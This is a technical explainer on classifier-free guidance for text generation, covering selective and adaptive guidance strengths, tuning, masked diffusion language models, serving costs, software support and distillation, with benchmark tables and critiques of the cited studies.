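In Minimal Test-Time Intervention, the method from Yang and colleagues, the software decides at each token whether to use guidance:

1. It runs the model as usual and computes the entropy of the next-token distribution.
2. If the entropy is at or below a threshold, it picks the next token in the ordinary way.
3. If the entropy is higher, it temporarily adds the "OUTPUT ERROR" cue and runs the model again to get the subtracted predictions. The model keeps a cache of its earlier computations, so it only has to process the added words.
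4. It combines the two predictions at γ = 1.5, picks a token and discards the added words.

Yang and colleagues don't state the unit of entropy. If they use natural logarithms, a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20%.

They chose to guide uncertain tokens because wrong answers to mathematics problems had higher total entropy than right ones, and a small share of the tokens contributed much of it. Wrong answers may have higher totals partly because they are longer, since entropy is summed over the whole answer. More direct evidence is that when they guided every token of Qwen3-8B on a programming test, most of the model's top choices stayed the same, and those that changed were mainly at high-entropy positions.

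The table compares no guidance, uniform guidance and selective guidance. The first three columns of scores are averages over six benchmarks of general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, with greedy decoding. One programming benchmark has two parts and counts twice in the average. The other columns are for AIME 2024, with eight answers sampled for each of 30 problems at a temperature of 0.6. The selective guidance scores are the best results from five entropy thresholds between 0.1 and 2, with the chosen threshold in brackets.

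| Model | Six benchmarks, none | Six benchmarks, uniform | Six benchmarks, selective | AIME, none | AIME, uniform | AIME, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 61.70 | 65.19 | 70.98 (0.5) | 54.17 | 48.33 | 62.92 (1.0) |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 66.82 | 67.66 | 68.70 (0.1) | 60.00 | 65.00 | 71.25 (1.0) |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.41 | 79.37 | 82.79 (0.5) | 73.75 | 73.34 | 78.34 (1.5) |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.33 | 82.48 | 85.33 (0.5) | 78.33 | 75.42 | 81.67 (1.0) |
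| Qwen3-32B | 88.67 | 86.02 | 89.67 (1.0) | 79.58 | 72.92 | 84.58 (0.5) |

Uniform guidance gave these reasoning models little benefit. It lowered the AIME score of four of them, although Qwen3-8B's score fell by only one answer out of 240. In one example, it made Qwen3-8B repeatedly state a claim and then retract it. Selective guidance beat uniform guidance on every model in both tests, while changing the predictions for at most a third of the tokens.

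The largest average gain, 9.3 points for DeepSeek-R1-7B, is partly due to a poor baseline. With greedy decoding, the unguided model often repeated itself and scored 29.3% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Selective guidance raised that score to 51.5%, which accounts for about a third of the average gain. Repetition may have lowered the baseline on other tests too. The model's 8.8-point gain on AIME with sampling is therefore a better measure of the effect of guidance.

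Choosing the threshold on the test questions also overstates the method's benefit. Yang and colleagues recommend choosing it on held-out data but report results for every threshold on the benchmarks themselves. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, selective guidance still raised every model's six-benchmark average, by 0.9 to 9.3 points over no guidance. On AIME, the fixed threshold gave an average gain of 3.3 points but lowered DeepSeek-R1-7B's score by 2.5 points. Picking the best threshold for each model gave an average gain of 6.6 points.

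With a threshold of 2, the software guided about one in 10,000 of Ling-mini-2.0's tokens, yet the AIME score was 5 points higher than without guidance. Guiding one early token can change the rest of a solution, but the higher score is at least as likely to be due to chance.

Yang and colleagues tested whether guiding confident tokens does harm by splitting the positions at an entropy of 1.5. Qwen3-8B scored 73.8% without guidance, 78.3% when they guided only the tokens above that entropy, and 71.7% when they guided only the rest. The drop below the unguided score is five answers, so the evidence of harm is weak. Skipping the confident tokens at least doesn't seem to lower the score on mathematics.

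These results may not carry over to system prompts. The subtracted run in this method still includes the full prompt, so guidance doesn't specifically strengthen the prompt's influence. Entropy also measures the model's uncertainty, not whether its output follows the instructions. A chatbot that should be enthusiastic might give "The" a probability of 95% as its first word. A selective method would not guide that token, even though it doesn't fit the prompt.

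### Varying the strength

An entropy threshold switches guidance fully on or off. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, use a gradual version:

γ = 1 + maximum extra push · [1 − (probability of the top token − probability of the second)]

The method adds 7% of the maximum extra guidance when the top two tokens have probabilities of 95% and 2%, and 95% of the maximum when they have probabilities of 40% and 35%. The models in this study pass each token through the same layers several times, and the method subtracts the prediction available after the first pass. Like contrastive decoding, it amplifies what the extra computation adds and leaves the prompt unchanged.

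On AIME 2024, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking's accuracy rose from 61.9% to 70.6% with a fixed strength and to 73.3% with the gradual rule. On AIME 2025, the fixed strength did slightly better. Averaged over three mathematics tests, the gradual rule added only 0.6 points to the gain from a fixed strength, so most of the improvement came from the subtraction. Guidance also raised the share of problems solved at least once in ten attempts, by about 4 points on average with either rule.

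#### Following the divergence

AdaCAD sets the strength by how much the document changes the model's predictions. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, or JSD, which compares two distributions p and q with their average, m:

JSD(p, q) = ½ · KL(p‖m) + ½ · KL(q‖m)

With logarithms to base 2, the JSD is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no tokens in common. AdaCAD uses γ = 1 + JSD at each token, so the strength stays between 1 and 2.

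In the four-token example, the JSD is about 0.03, so γ is 1.03 and D's probability barely rises above 1%. D's likelihood ratio is 100, but D has little influence on the JSD because the JSD weights tokens by their probability. Guidance therefore stays weak at a position where a rare token has an extreme ratio but the prompt changes little else.

Guidance was stronger when the documents conflicted more with the model. With Llama 3 70B, the highest γ in an answer averaged 1.45 on questions with altered documents and 1.28 on questions whose documents agreed with the model. The JSD tends to be low at the start of longer texts, so AdaCAD keeps γ at 1.3 or above for summaries, which makes it closer to a fixed strength with occasional increases.

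For Llama 3 8B, average accuracy over six question sets was 60.4% with ordinary decoding, 49.1% with a fixed γ of 2 and 62.5% with AdaCAD. AdaCAD's improvement over ordinary decoding came from the set with altered documents, where it raised accuracy from 47.8% to 62.3%, though γ = 2 reached 77.9%. Over the other five sets, AdaCAD mostly avoided the loss of accuracy that γ = 2 caused. It was within a point of ordinary decoding on all four base models, slightly ahead on two and slightly behind on two.

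The results for summaries were better. When Llama 3 70B summarized meetings, its score for consistency with the source rose from 76.7 to 83.9 with a fixed strength of γ = 1.5, and to 85.1 with AdaCAD. The fixed strength achieved most of the gain.

Jiang and colleagues reran AdaCAD on four base models, and it did worse than ordinary decoding on three. They think its weakness is that a large divergence can mean either that the document is correcting the model or that it is misleading the model. Their own rule, Adaptive Regime Routing, sets γ to 1 + JSD when the document raises the probability of the model's top choice, and to 1 − JSD otherwise. They treat higher confidence as a sign that the document is right.

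The table gives the percentage of exact answers with ordinary decoding and with this rule.

| Model | Document corrects the model | Document is false, model was right | Both are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 59.5 → 75.0 | 4.5 → 33.3 | 64.8 → 76.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 91.3 → 88.0 | 5.3 → 22.5 | 82.8 → 82.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.5 → 85.8 | 1.0 → 15.8 | 86.0 → 88.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 86.5 → 84.3 | 1.8 → 17.0 | 93.8 → 93.8 |

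The rule helps most when the document is false, though the models still got at least two thirds of those questions wrong. Three of the four models lost 2 to 4 points when the document was right and they were wrong, although the paper reports no loss elsewhere. Confidence is an imperfect sign of truth, because a clearly written false statement can make a model very confident.

An operator who strengthens a system prompt already trusts it, so there is less reason to let γ fall below 1. But an automatic rule that can only increase the influence of documents from a search engine is risky.

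In masked diffusion language models, the guidance strength can also change from one filling-in step to the next. *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* trains a controller to choose the strength, and *Adaptive Guidance for Retrieval-Augmented Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) lowers it when a retrieved document doesn't contain the answer.

### A tuning procedure

None of the automatic rules has done well enough across tasks to replace tuning. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* recommends a two-stage search for activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals and also ruins the text when it is too strong. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) first finds the strength at which the output clearly degenerates, then looks below it for the strongest effect that keeps quality within a set limit. The same approach suits guidance:

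1. Settle the prompt, the subtracted prompt, the temperature and any plausibility threshold first. Changing any of them can change the best γ.
2. Collect a few hundred realistic test cases, and set some aside for a final check. Include cases where guidance could do harm, such as relevant questions that a restricted chatbot should answer or documents that contain mistakes.
3. Raise γ in large steps until the text visibly breaks down. If the subtracted prompt is nearly the same as the main one, this may not happen until well above 3.
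4. Below that point, compare a few strengths, such as 1, 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3, on the same test cases. Finer steps are rarely worthwhile, since a test with 500 cases has a margin of error of about 4 points. Always include γ = 1.
5. Measure adherence, correctness and diversity together. A program or a blind judge can check whether each reply follows the prompt, a separate set of tasks with known answers can reveal lost accuracy, and several samples per prompt can show whether the replies are becoming alike. Reply length and refusals of reasonable requests also need checking.
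6. Choose the lowest strength whose adherence is within the margin of error of the best, provided that correctness and diversity remain acceptable. Then compare it once with γ = 1 on the cases set aside.

If uniform guidance improves adherence but lowers accuracy, selective guidance is worth trying, with its entropy threshold tuned on the same held-out cases. A new version of the model needs another sweep, because further training can leave guidance with little benefit, as it did for Llama 3.1 8B.

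## Guidance in masked diffusion language models

A masked diffusion language model starts from the prompt and a row of mask tokens, placeholders for text it hasn't generated yet, and fills them in over several steps. Most tests of guidance use LLaDA or Dream, open models with 8 and 7 billion parameters. The guidance formula is the same as for left-to-right models, but it applies to many positions at once, and the order in which the model fills them affects the result.

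### Filling in the masks

During training, the software masks a random share of the tokens in a text, and the model learns to predict them from the words on both sides. LLaDA then writes a reply as follows:

1. The software sets a length, such as 256 tokens, and puts a mask at every position in the reply.
2. The model predicts a distribution for each masked position from the prompt and any words already in place.
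3. The software picks a token for every masked position, keeps those with the highest probability and turns the rest back into masks.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no masks remain.

A model that generates 256 tokens in 256 steps fills in one token per step. Using fewer steps is faster, but the model can't condition tokens chosen in the same step on each other. Many set-ups divide the reply into blocks and fill the blocks from left to right. Jeon and Ham (2026) point out in *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models* that a token normally stays fixed once it is in place.

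Guidance runs the model a second time at each step. In the usual scheme, often called unsupervised guidance, the second run takes the same partial reply as input, but with masks in place of the prompt. Guidance then combines the logits from the two runs at every masked position. Jeon and Ham trace unsupervised guidance to 2024 work by Nie and colleagues.

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France and the partial reply is "[blank] is the capital of France". The run without the prompt can predict "Paris" from the later words, so the likelihood ratio between the runs with and without the prompt is near 1 and guidance adds little. At the first step, the input to the run without the prompt is all masks, and its predictions probably differ most from those made with the prompt.

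A masked prompt is also different from no prompt, because a mask marks text that the model should predict. Jeon and Ham argue that this leaves the role of the second run unclear. As with left-to-right models, a chat model may handle the second run less well than a base model. For masked models, this would be because chat training usually masks only the reply.

### How the order of filling changes the result

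*What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (He, Rojas and Tao, 2025) derives the exact output of guidance for texts of one and two tokens, assuming perfect predictions. The sampler in this analysis reveals tokens at random times, and guidance changes the rate at which a mask turns into each possible token.

For a single token, the sampler draws from the guided distribution. If the prompt asks for one class of text among several, guidance moves probability from tokens the requested class shares with others to tokens unique to it. The unique tokens keep their probabilities relative to one another. If the class shares no tokens with the others, guidance has no effect at any strength.

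With two tokens, the sampler no longer reaches the whole-text target. The formula of He and colleagues amounts to

probability of a text ∝ whole-text weight · (1/Z₂ + 1/Z₁)

Here Z₂ is the normalizer for the second token after the first is in place, and Z₁ is the normalizer for the first token after the second is in place. Left-to-right generation has only the 1/Z₂ term.

The earlier two-token example shows the effect. The first token is A or B, the second is "yes" or "no", and the prompt matters only after B, where it raises "yes" from 50% to 90%. At γ = 2, the chance of getting B depends on which token comes first:

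| Order of filling | Chance of B |
|---|---|
| First token, then second | 50% |
| Second token, then first | 65% |
| Random order, with guidance acting on the rates | 58% |
| Whole-text guidance | 62% |

If the model fills the second position first, guidance pushes it towards "yes", which makes B the more likely first token. Filling from left to right misses this effect entirely, while the reverse order overshoots the target.

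Guiding each position separately also favours distinctive words over distinctive combinations of words. A phrase may occur only in the requested class even though each of its words is common elsewhere. Whole-text guidance would boost such a phrase as much as one made of rare, class-specific words. In the two-token analysis, the phrase's share of the output instead falls towards zero as γ grows, provided that the class also contains texts whose individual words are distinctive.

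### Normalization

Guidance on the rates also makes tokens appear too soon. If a token has probability s of still being masked at some point without guidance, that probability becomes s^Z with guidance. In the four-token example from the formula section, Z is about 2.2 at γ = 2, so a 50% chance of still being masked would fall to 22%. At γ = 3, Z is 102, so guided sampling would have revealed 64% of such tokens by the time ordinary sampling had revealed 1%.

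A sampler with a limited number of steps handles such a sudden change badly, because it may fill many positions before there is enough text to keep them consistent. *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance in Masked Diffusion* (Rojas, Lai and colleagues, 2025) fixes this with one line of code that divides the guided rates by Z. Guidance then affects which token appears but not how soon. The result still depends on the order in which positions are filled. In the two-token example, a random order would still give B about 58% of the time.

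Rojas and colleagues tested the fix with LLaDA-8B-Instruct on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model wrote up to 256 tokens in blocks of 32, taking 32 steps per block. Accuracy was higher with normalization at every guidance strength they plotted. They deliberately used a simple sampler without the confidence rule in step 3, so the scores aren't comparable with LLaDA's published results.

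In their image results, the benefit of normalization depends on guidance strength. Meissonic, a text-to-image model that also fills in masked tokens, scored 40.8 on a test of prompt adherence with normalization and 43.1 without it at γ = 3. The scores were 45.9 with normalization and 28.5 without it at γ = 6, and 44.7 and 19.9 at γ = 9.

LLaDA's usual sampler keeps a set number of tokens at each step and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, so guidance can't speed it up in this way and the fix probably matters little. Guidance can still change the order in which positions are filled, because the sampler fills a position sooner when guidance makes one token there look nearly certain.

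### Masking the uncertain words

*Adaptive Classifier-Free Guidance via Dynamic Low-Confidence Masking* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the masked prompt with an input that changes at every step. After the ordinary run, the method finds the tokens already in place where the model is least confident. It masks 70% of them in a temporary copy of the text and runs the model on that copy to get the predictions to subtract. The published algorithm counts the prompt's tokens among the candidates for masking.

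Li and colleagues describe this as making the model reconsider its uncertain choices, but those choices stay in the actual text. The subtracted run lacks the uncertain words, so guidance amplifies their influence on the words not yet generated. This helps if the uncertain words are right, but if one is wrong, guidance could make the rest of the reply consistent with the mistake.

The table shows LLaDA-8B's percentage scores from the original paper and from Jeon and Ham's attempt to reproduce the method.

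| Study and test | No guidance | Standard guidance | Adaptive guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, GPQA | 26.1 | 29.4 | 33.3 |
| Li and colleagues, GSM8K | 70.7 | 70.8 | 73.5 |
| Li and colleagues, Sudoku | 35.0 | 34.0 | 42.0 |
| Li and colleagues, ARC-challenge | 45.5 | 46.3 | 47.8 |
| Jeon and Ham, GSM8K | 46.7 | 36.7 | 34.7 |
| Jeon and Ham, HumanEval | 12.2 | 7.9 | 11.6 |
| Jeon and Ham, ARC | 43.3 | 42.4 | 45.7 |

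The two studies disagree most on GSM8K, where adaptive guidance gained 3 points in one and lost 12 in the other. The unguided scores are also 24 points apart, so the decoding settings must have differed greatly. The gap is even larger for Dream-7B, which scored 76.9% on GSM8K without guidance in Li and colleagues' study and 3.9% in Jeon and Ham's. Jeon and Ham's study is therefore weak evidence about guidance in a well-configured model, but it shows that the gains depend on the set-up.

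Changing the guidance strength γ had little effect on adaptive guidance. On ARC-challenge, accuracy stayed between 47.5% and 47.8% at every γ from 1.5 to 3. The share of tokens masked mattered somewhat more. Accuracy rose from 45.9% at a share of 10% to 47.8% at 70%, then fell to 46.0% at 90%. Li and colleagues measured these accuracies on the test questions, so the 70% setting may suit that test better than others.

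### When guidance can stop

*Commitment Before Realization*, the 2026 study that found both helpful and harmful effects of guidance within every set of prompts, also measured how long guidance remains useful. The researchers started from the same partly filled text and completed the reply many times with guidance and many times without it. If both sets of replies satisfy the prompt equally often, further guidance doesn't help.

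They define the commitment horizon as the earliest step where turning guidance off, then or at any later step tested, lowers the success rate by no more than a small tolerance. They tested seven switch points between 5% and 60% of the way through generation. LLaDA-Instruct generated 64 tokens in 64 steps at γ = 3, with 200 prompts for each of 13 tasks.

| Task | Success, guided throughout | Success, guidance off at the horizon | Median horizon | Prompts with no safe switch |
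|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include three keywords | 82.8% | 81.9% | 22% of steps | 27% |
| Include ten keywords | 76.2% | 75.0% | 39% | 42% |
| Meet a length requirement | 82.1% | 83.7% | 16% | 27% |
| Express a sentiment | 66.6% | 70.8% | 30% | 46% |
| Avoid commas | 86.5% | 84.7% | 24% | 24% |

On all 13 tasks, the loss from stopping guidance early stayed within the 3-point margin the researchers had set in advance. At the median horizon, 70% of positions were still masked on the keyword tasks, 78% on length and 55% on sentiment. Whether the text would satisfy the prompt was apparently settled long before most of its words were. On sentiment, stopping early raised the success rate by 4 points, so late guidance was harmful there.

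This result includes prompts for which no switch point up to 60% was safe (last column). Guidance stayed on until the end for these prompts, so a match with full guidance was guaranteed. On one of the 13 tasks, this applied to every prompt.

On keywords, length and sentiment, using each prompt's own horizon as the cut-off beat the best shared cut-off by 10 to 13 points. Finding a horizon takes many trial completions, so *Commitment Before Realization* also trained a predictor on signals such as the model's confidence and entropy. The predicted horizons worked about as well as the measured ones when the sampler filled eight tokens at a time after the cut-off. A later fixed cut-off for each task scored about 12 points higher still because it kept guidance on longer. An operator who can accept the extra runs would do better to stop guidance late.

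The paper also derives a formula for when one guided step helps:

change in the chance of success per unit of γ, at γ = 1 = Cov[log likelihood ratio, chance of success afterwards]

The covariance is taken over the possible next versions of the text, and the chance of success assumes that guidance is off from then on. Suppose the next word is "Oh" with a probability of 10% or "The" with a probability of 90%, and that without the prompt these probabilities are 1% and 99%. If replies that begin with "Oh" satisfy the prompt 90% of the time and replies that begin with "The" do so 20% of the time, the covariance is about 0.15. Raising γ from 1 to 1.1 would therefore raise the success rate from 27% to about 28.5%. If both openings led to success equally often, the covariance would be zero and guidance couldn't help at that step.

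### Early guidance or late guidance

Rojas and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In their two-token analysis, each token follows the guidance strength used when the model fills it in, and the output most resembles what the later strength alone would produce. They therefore recommend weak guidance at first and stronger guidance later. On ImageNet images, increasing the strength during generation improved FID, while decreasing it made FID worse. A gradual increase worked better than a sudden one. They did not test schedules on text.

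*Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* did, with LLaDA-8B-Instruct. It also trained a small network to choose the strength during generation. The network's inputs are the number of steps taken, how much of the text is still masked, how well the draft meets the requirement so far, the last strength used and the model's average confidence. At each of 30 decision points, it picks one of 13 strengths from γ = 1 to γ = 4. It receives a reward only when the text is finished, based on success at the task, fluency and, where relevant, preserved meaning.

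The software then averages the network's choices over many runs into one fixed schedule per task, so generation doesn't need the network. The table compares this schedule with the best constant strength and with schedules that rise or fall linearly between γ = 1 and γ = 4. Each cell gives the success rate, then perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text.

| Task | Constant | Rising | Falling | Learned |
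|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include ten keywords | 71.4% / 61 | 73.8% / 62 | 66.2% / 89 | 74.6% / 56 |
| Shorten to 40–80% of the length | 76.0% / 302 | 85.4% / 375 | 65.6% / 397 | 92.8% / 206 |
| Turn a positive sentence negative | 99.0% / 185 | 98.6% / 346 | 98.4% / 165 | 99.4% / 145 |
| Turn a negative sentence positive | 32.8% / 137 | 38.0% / 301 | 27.0% / 99 | 40.2% / 110 |

With 500 examples, the learned schedule's 17-point gain on length is far larger than chance would explain, but its 3-point gain on keywords is within the margin of error. The perplexity gains are also less impressive because the reward used the same GPT-2 perplexity to measure fluency.

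Rising schedules clearly beat falling ones on three of the four tasks, although they made the sentiment rewrites much less fluent. This supports Rojas and colleagues and seems to conflict with the finding that guidance is mostly needed early. However, the two experiments measure different things. Switching guidance off shows how much late guidance adds after early guidance has been applied, not how well late guidance would work by itself.

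The falling schedule also starts at γ = 4, before any text is in place, when an error in either set of predictions can affect everything that follows. Starting at 4 may be too strong for some tasks; the switch-off experiment used γ = 3. For keywords and length, the learned schedules rise during the first half and then fall. For sentiment, they start high (about γ = 3.5 when the target is negative) and then decline. No simple schedule suits all these tasks, so the sensible candidates to test are a constant strength, a gradual rise, and a constant strength that stops around the middle.

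### Strengthening distant context in a single run

Global Context Guidance, from Jeon and Ham, drops the second run and changes the model's internal signals instead. They had built test documents with blanks in the middle and the necessary clues on either side. LLaDA's accuracy fell as the clues moved further from the blanks, so it seemed to rely too much on nearby words.

A model's attention has many parallel units, called heads, in each layer. Some heads mostly draw on nearby words and others on distant ones. Jeon and Ham take the quarter of heads in each layer that look furthest and the quarter that look least far. In the layers where the long-range heads matter most, they split each long-range head's output into a part that the short-range heads could reproduce and a remainder. They then enlarge the remainder:

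new output = old output + 0.3 · (old output − reproducible part)

This has the same form as guidance at γ = 1.3, with the short-range signal as the baseline. But it amplifies anything far away, whether in the prompt or the reply, so it doesn't specifically strengthen a system prompt.

On LLaDA-8B, the method raised ARC from 43.3% to 46.2%, GSM8K from 46.7% to 48.4%, and Ruler, a test of long documents, from 26.2% to 29.5%. HumanEval rose from 12.2% to 12.8%, which is one more problem solved. None of the scores fell, whereas both two-run methods lowered several. As before, the low unguided scores weaken the comparison.

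### Lessons for left-to-right models

The covariance formula and the switch-off test apply to any model that builds a text step by step. An operator could guide only the first 20 or 50 tokens of a chatbot's reply and check whether the reply follows the prompt less closely. Safety prompts would be a good place to start because the opening words of the reply matter so much there.

The guidance horizons measured on LLaDA don't carry over to left-to-right models. After a fifth of its steps, LLaDA may have placed words throughout the reply, including a required keyword near the end. A left-to-right model has by then written only the first fifth of the text, so it hasn't reached a keyword that belongs in the last sentence. It would probably need guidance for longer on tasks that require such a keyword.

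Left-to-right sampling, which draws exactly one token per step, already includes normalization. Global Context Guidance can run on a left-to-right model, but Jeon and Ham found almost no benefit on Llama 3.2 3B. At the default setting, three of four scores fell by up to 0.4 points and the fourth rose by 0.6. They suggest that a left-to-right model needs distant context less because all the words just before the next one are already in place.

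The clearest advantage of masked models is that they can revise tokens they have already filled in. *Commitment Before Realization* took 396 prompts on which generation had gone wrong, turned three of the filled positions back into masks and resumed guided generation. At the earlier of two restart points, the success rate rose from 23% to 38% when the positions were chosen by the model's confidence, and to between 39% and 41% when they were chosen using trial completions, which take more compute. A left-to-right model has to delete everything from the first mistake onwards and write it again, because it chose each later token based on the ones before it.

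## Computing cost, adoption and training guidance into the model

Guidance runs the model twice at every step of generation, in both left-to-right and masked models, so it takes about twice the computation of ordinary sampling. The operator has to run this extra computation for every reply unless a developer has trained the effect of guidance into the model.

### Two runs and two caches

In every layer, a left-to-right model's attention mechanism computes a key and a value for each token. The key determines how much later tokens draw on that token, and the value holds the information they draw. Neither changes as the text grows, so the software stores them in a key-value cache and computes new ones only for the latest token. This saves a lot of work compared with processing the whole text again for each new token.

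Suppose a model has 8 billion parameters, which take up 16 gigabytes, and 32 layers. Each layer caches 2,048 numbers per token at two bytes per number, so the cache grows by 131 kilobytes per token. A conversation of 8,000 tokens then needs about 1 gigabyte of cache.

Guidance needs a cache for each run, because a token's keys and values depend on the text before it. The runs can share cache entries only up to the first token where their inputs differ. A system prompt usually comes first, so changing one word of it in one run means storing nearly the whole conversation twice. Guidance needs much less extra memory when the subtracted run leaves out a long document. If the document makes up 7,500 of the 8,000 tokens, the second cache holds 500 tokens and adds about 6% to cache memory.

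Yang and colleagues warn that keeping two caches makes generation much less efficient on modern chips and makes serving software such as vLLM worse at handling long texts. Their selective method avoids the second cache by adding its cue at the end of the text.

### What batching saves

The software can put both inputs through the network as a batch. To produce one token for one user, the chip has to read every parameter from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. With a batch of two, the chip reads the parameters once for both inputs.

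In the example, a chip that reads 1,000 gigabytes per second takes 17 milliseconds per token to read the parameters and one full cache. Two separate runs take 34 milliseconds, but running them as a batch takes 18, because the chip reads only the cache twice. Someone running a model on their own machine may therefore hardly notice the slowdown.

A busy server gains much less from batching the two passes, because it already batches requests from many users and a guided conversation takes up two places that could have gone to two customers. With 40 gigabytes free for caches, the server could hold 40 ordinary conversations of 8,000 tokens but only 20 guided ones. Batching also does little to speed up reading a long prompt, because the model processes many of the prompt's tokens at once and the arithmetic is already the bottleneck.

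### Guidance or a model twice the size

For about the same computation as guidance, an operator could run an unguided model with twice as many parameters. Sanchez and colleagues compared the two options on nine benchmarks. They found no statistically significant difference on five, while the guided model did better on two and the larger model did better on two.

This doesn't prove that guidance is as good as doubling the model's size. A non-significant result is compatible with no difference, but it may also be compatible with a large one. Suppose the larger model is 3 points better, and the measured difference has a standard error of 2 points. A test at the usual 5% level would detect the advantage only about a third of the time. If the measured difference were 1 point, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −3 to 5 points.

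To show that the two options are equivalent, researchers would have to decide beforehand on the largest difference that would not matter, such as 1 point, and then show that the whole interval lies within that margin. That takes precise measurements, and Sanchez and colleagues had only 15 models from three families.

The results also vary more between tasks than the count of five out of nine shows. With guidance, LLaMA-7B beat the unguided LLaMA-65B on LAMBADA but stayed about 20 points behind it on SciQ, and on WinoGrande the second run lowered the smaller model's score.

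Memory may be the deciding factor in practice. In the example, a model twice the size needs another 16 gigabytes for its parameters, while guidance needs at most another gigabyte for a conversation of 8,000 tokens. Guidance is therefore more attractive on a machine that can't hold the larger model.

### Support in open software

Sanchez and colleagues report that two leading open-source projects adopted their method: Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, and llama.cpp, a program for running them on ordinary computers.

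In Transformers, γ is set with `guidance_scale`. Roman S (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance for LLMs Performance Enhancing*, quotes the documentation of version 4.47.1, which describes a weighted average of the logits from the main prompt and those from an empty or negative prompt. The component, `UnbatchedClassifierFreeGuidanceLogitsProcessor`, runs the two inputs separately, as its name suggests, so it loses the efficiency gain from batching.

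Transformers has since moved to version 5. The Chinese edition of Hugging Face's generation manual, *用于生成的工具*, listed 5.8.1 as the stable release in May 2026, so code written for version 4 needs checking against the installed release.

llama.cpp called the guidance strength `cfg_scale`, with a default of 1, and used `cfg_negative_prompt` for the text of the subtracted run. A code change, *llama : apply classifier-free guidance to logits directly (#4951)*, applied guidance to the raw logits before any repetition penalty, so the penalty acted on the guided scores. A later rewrite, *llama : refactor sampling v2 (#9294)*, introduced a new interface for sampling methods, and instructions written before it may no longer work.

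With either program, a user can quickly check whether the guidance setting works by using greedy decoding to answer the same prompt at γ = 1 and γ = 3. If the two replies are identical, the program is probably not applying the setting.

At least one commercial service, the writing tool NovelAI, offers guidance for text. NovelAI describes it as an experimental sampling method for advanced users and warns that the extra passes can slow the output.

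### Why few language models use it

In May 2026, *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* observed that guidance is not widely adopted for generating text with large language models. It said that guidance is also not widely adopted in vision-language models, which answer questions about images, because it doesn't reliably improve their performance.

This is a remark by researchers in the field, not a survey, and companies rarely publish how they sample from their models. But the remark fits the other evidence. On a busy server, guidance can halve the number of conversations the hardware supports, and it may do little for a model that has been through preference training. Customers of a closed model usually can't add guidance themselves, because they can't see all the logits.

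By contrast, most image models that generate tokens one after another use guidance. *Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation* tested three such models, with 0.7 to 8 billion parameters. With greedy decoding and no guidance, they produced images of almost a single colour, even when prompted for a bowl of oranges or a rose in a vase. Choosing tokens only by the difference between the prompted and unprompted logits, which is the limit of very high γ, gave images with too much texture.

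The plain images appear because the unprompted predictions dominate the prompted ones. With or without the prompt, the models tend to rank the same tokens highest, and these mostly repeat what came before. When a sequence began with one repeated token, the models chose that token for 52% to 75% of the remaining positions without the prompt and 55% to 75% with it. The researchers also found that the two sets of logits differed little relative to their size. This is weaker evidence, because raising a token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds by about 2.7 however large the logits are.

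The cause is that large parts of a typical picture are flat, so repeating the previous token is usually right. Suppose the next token should begin an orange object on a blue background. Without the prompt, blue has a probability of 95% and orange 2%. With the prompt, the probabilities are 70% and 28%. Greedy decoding still chooses blue, and can do so again at every later position. With guidance at γ = 2, orange becomes more than seven times as likely as blue. After the first orange token, the tendency to repeat tokens helps to complete the object.

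The researchers prove a version of this for a one-layer model trained on simplified images. As the images grow, the model's training loss approaches zero, yet without guidance greedy decoding never stops producing background, so poor training can't explain the failure. Greedy decoding makes the problem look worse than random sampling would, because random sampling would sometimes choose orange. But text rarely contains such long runs of one token, and language models write usable text without guidance.

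Because the two runs have so much in common, the researchers could also reduce the computation needed for the second one. In about half the layers, their method takes the attention weights from the prompted run, removes the prompt's share and rescales the rest, instead of computing new weights for the unprompted run. This saves about 25% of the attention computation across both runs, though the rest of the network still runs twice. Overall scores on a test of prompt adherence fell by 0.1 to 2.1 points. The method might also work for text, but the experiments covered only images.

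### Training the model on guided predictions

A developer who always uses the same guidance strength could train the model to make the guided predictions in a single run. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's output. For a language model, it would work as follows:

1. Generate replies to a large set of realistic prompts with guidance, and save the guided distribution at each token.
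2. Give a copy of the model the same prompts and replies, but no subtracted prompt.
3. Adjust the copy to reduce KL(guided‖copy) at every position.

In the four-token example at γ = 2, the copy would learn to give D a probability of 45.5% directly. Generation would then need one run and one cache. The copy would also learn the mistakes of guidance, including any nonsense words it promotes, but the developer could filter out bad replies before training.

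Training fixes both the strength and the subtracted prompt. Guiding the trained copy can still change the strength, but this brings back the second run. If the copy has learned γ = 2 and its unprompted predictions haven't changed, guiding it at 1.5 is equivalent to guiding the original model at 3, because the strengths multiply. Guiding it at 0.5 restores the original model's ordinary predictions. The developer could avoid the second run by making γ an input to the model, but the training would then have to cover a range of strengths.

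There seem to be no published tests of this kind of distillation for language models. For image models, Chen, Jiang and colleagues describe a method in *Visual Generation Without Guidance* that doesn't need a guided model to copy and can train a model from scratch. They report that it matches the performance of guidance while halving the computation needed for sampling.

The guidance formula shows why a developer doesn't need a guided model to start from. Rearranged, it gives

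prompted logit = (1/γ) · guided logit + (1 − 1/γ) · unprompted logit

The prompted logits are a weighted average of the guided and unprompted logits. At γ = 2, they lie halfway between the two. Ordinary training data provide targets for the prompted predictions, so a developer can train a network to output the guided logits by requiring this average to fit the data.

### Using the contrast to assign credit

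Guidance can also help in reinforcement learning, where a model generates several answers and training makes the better ones more likely. A common method, GRPO, gives each answer an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, regardless of how much it contributed to the reward.

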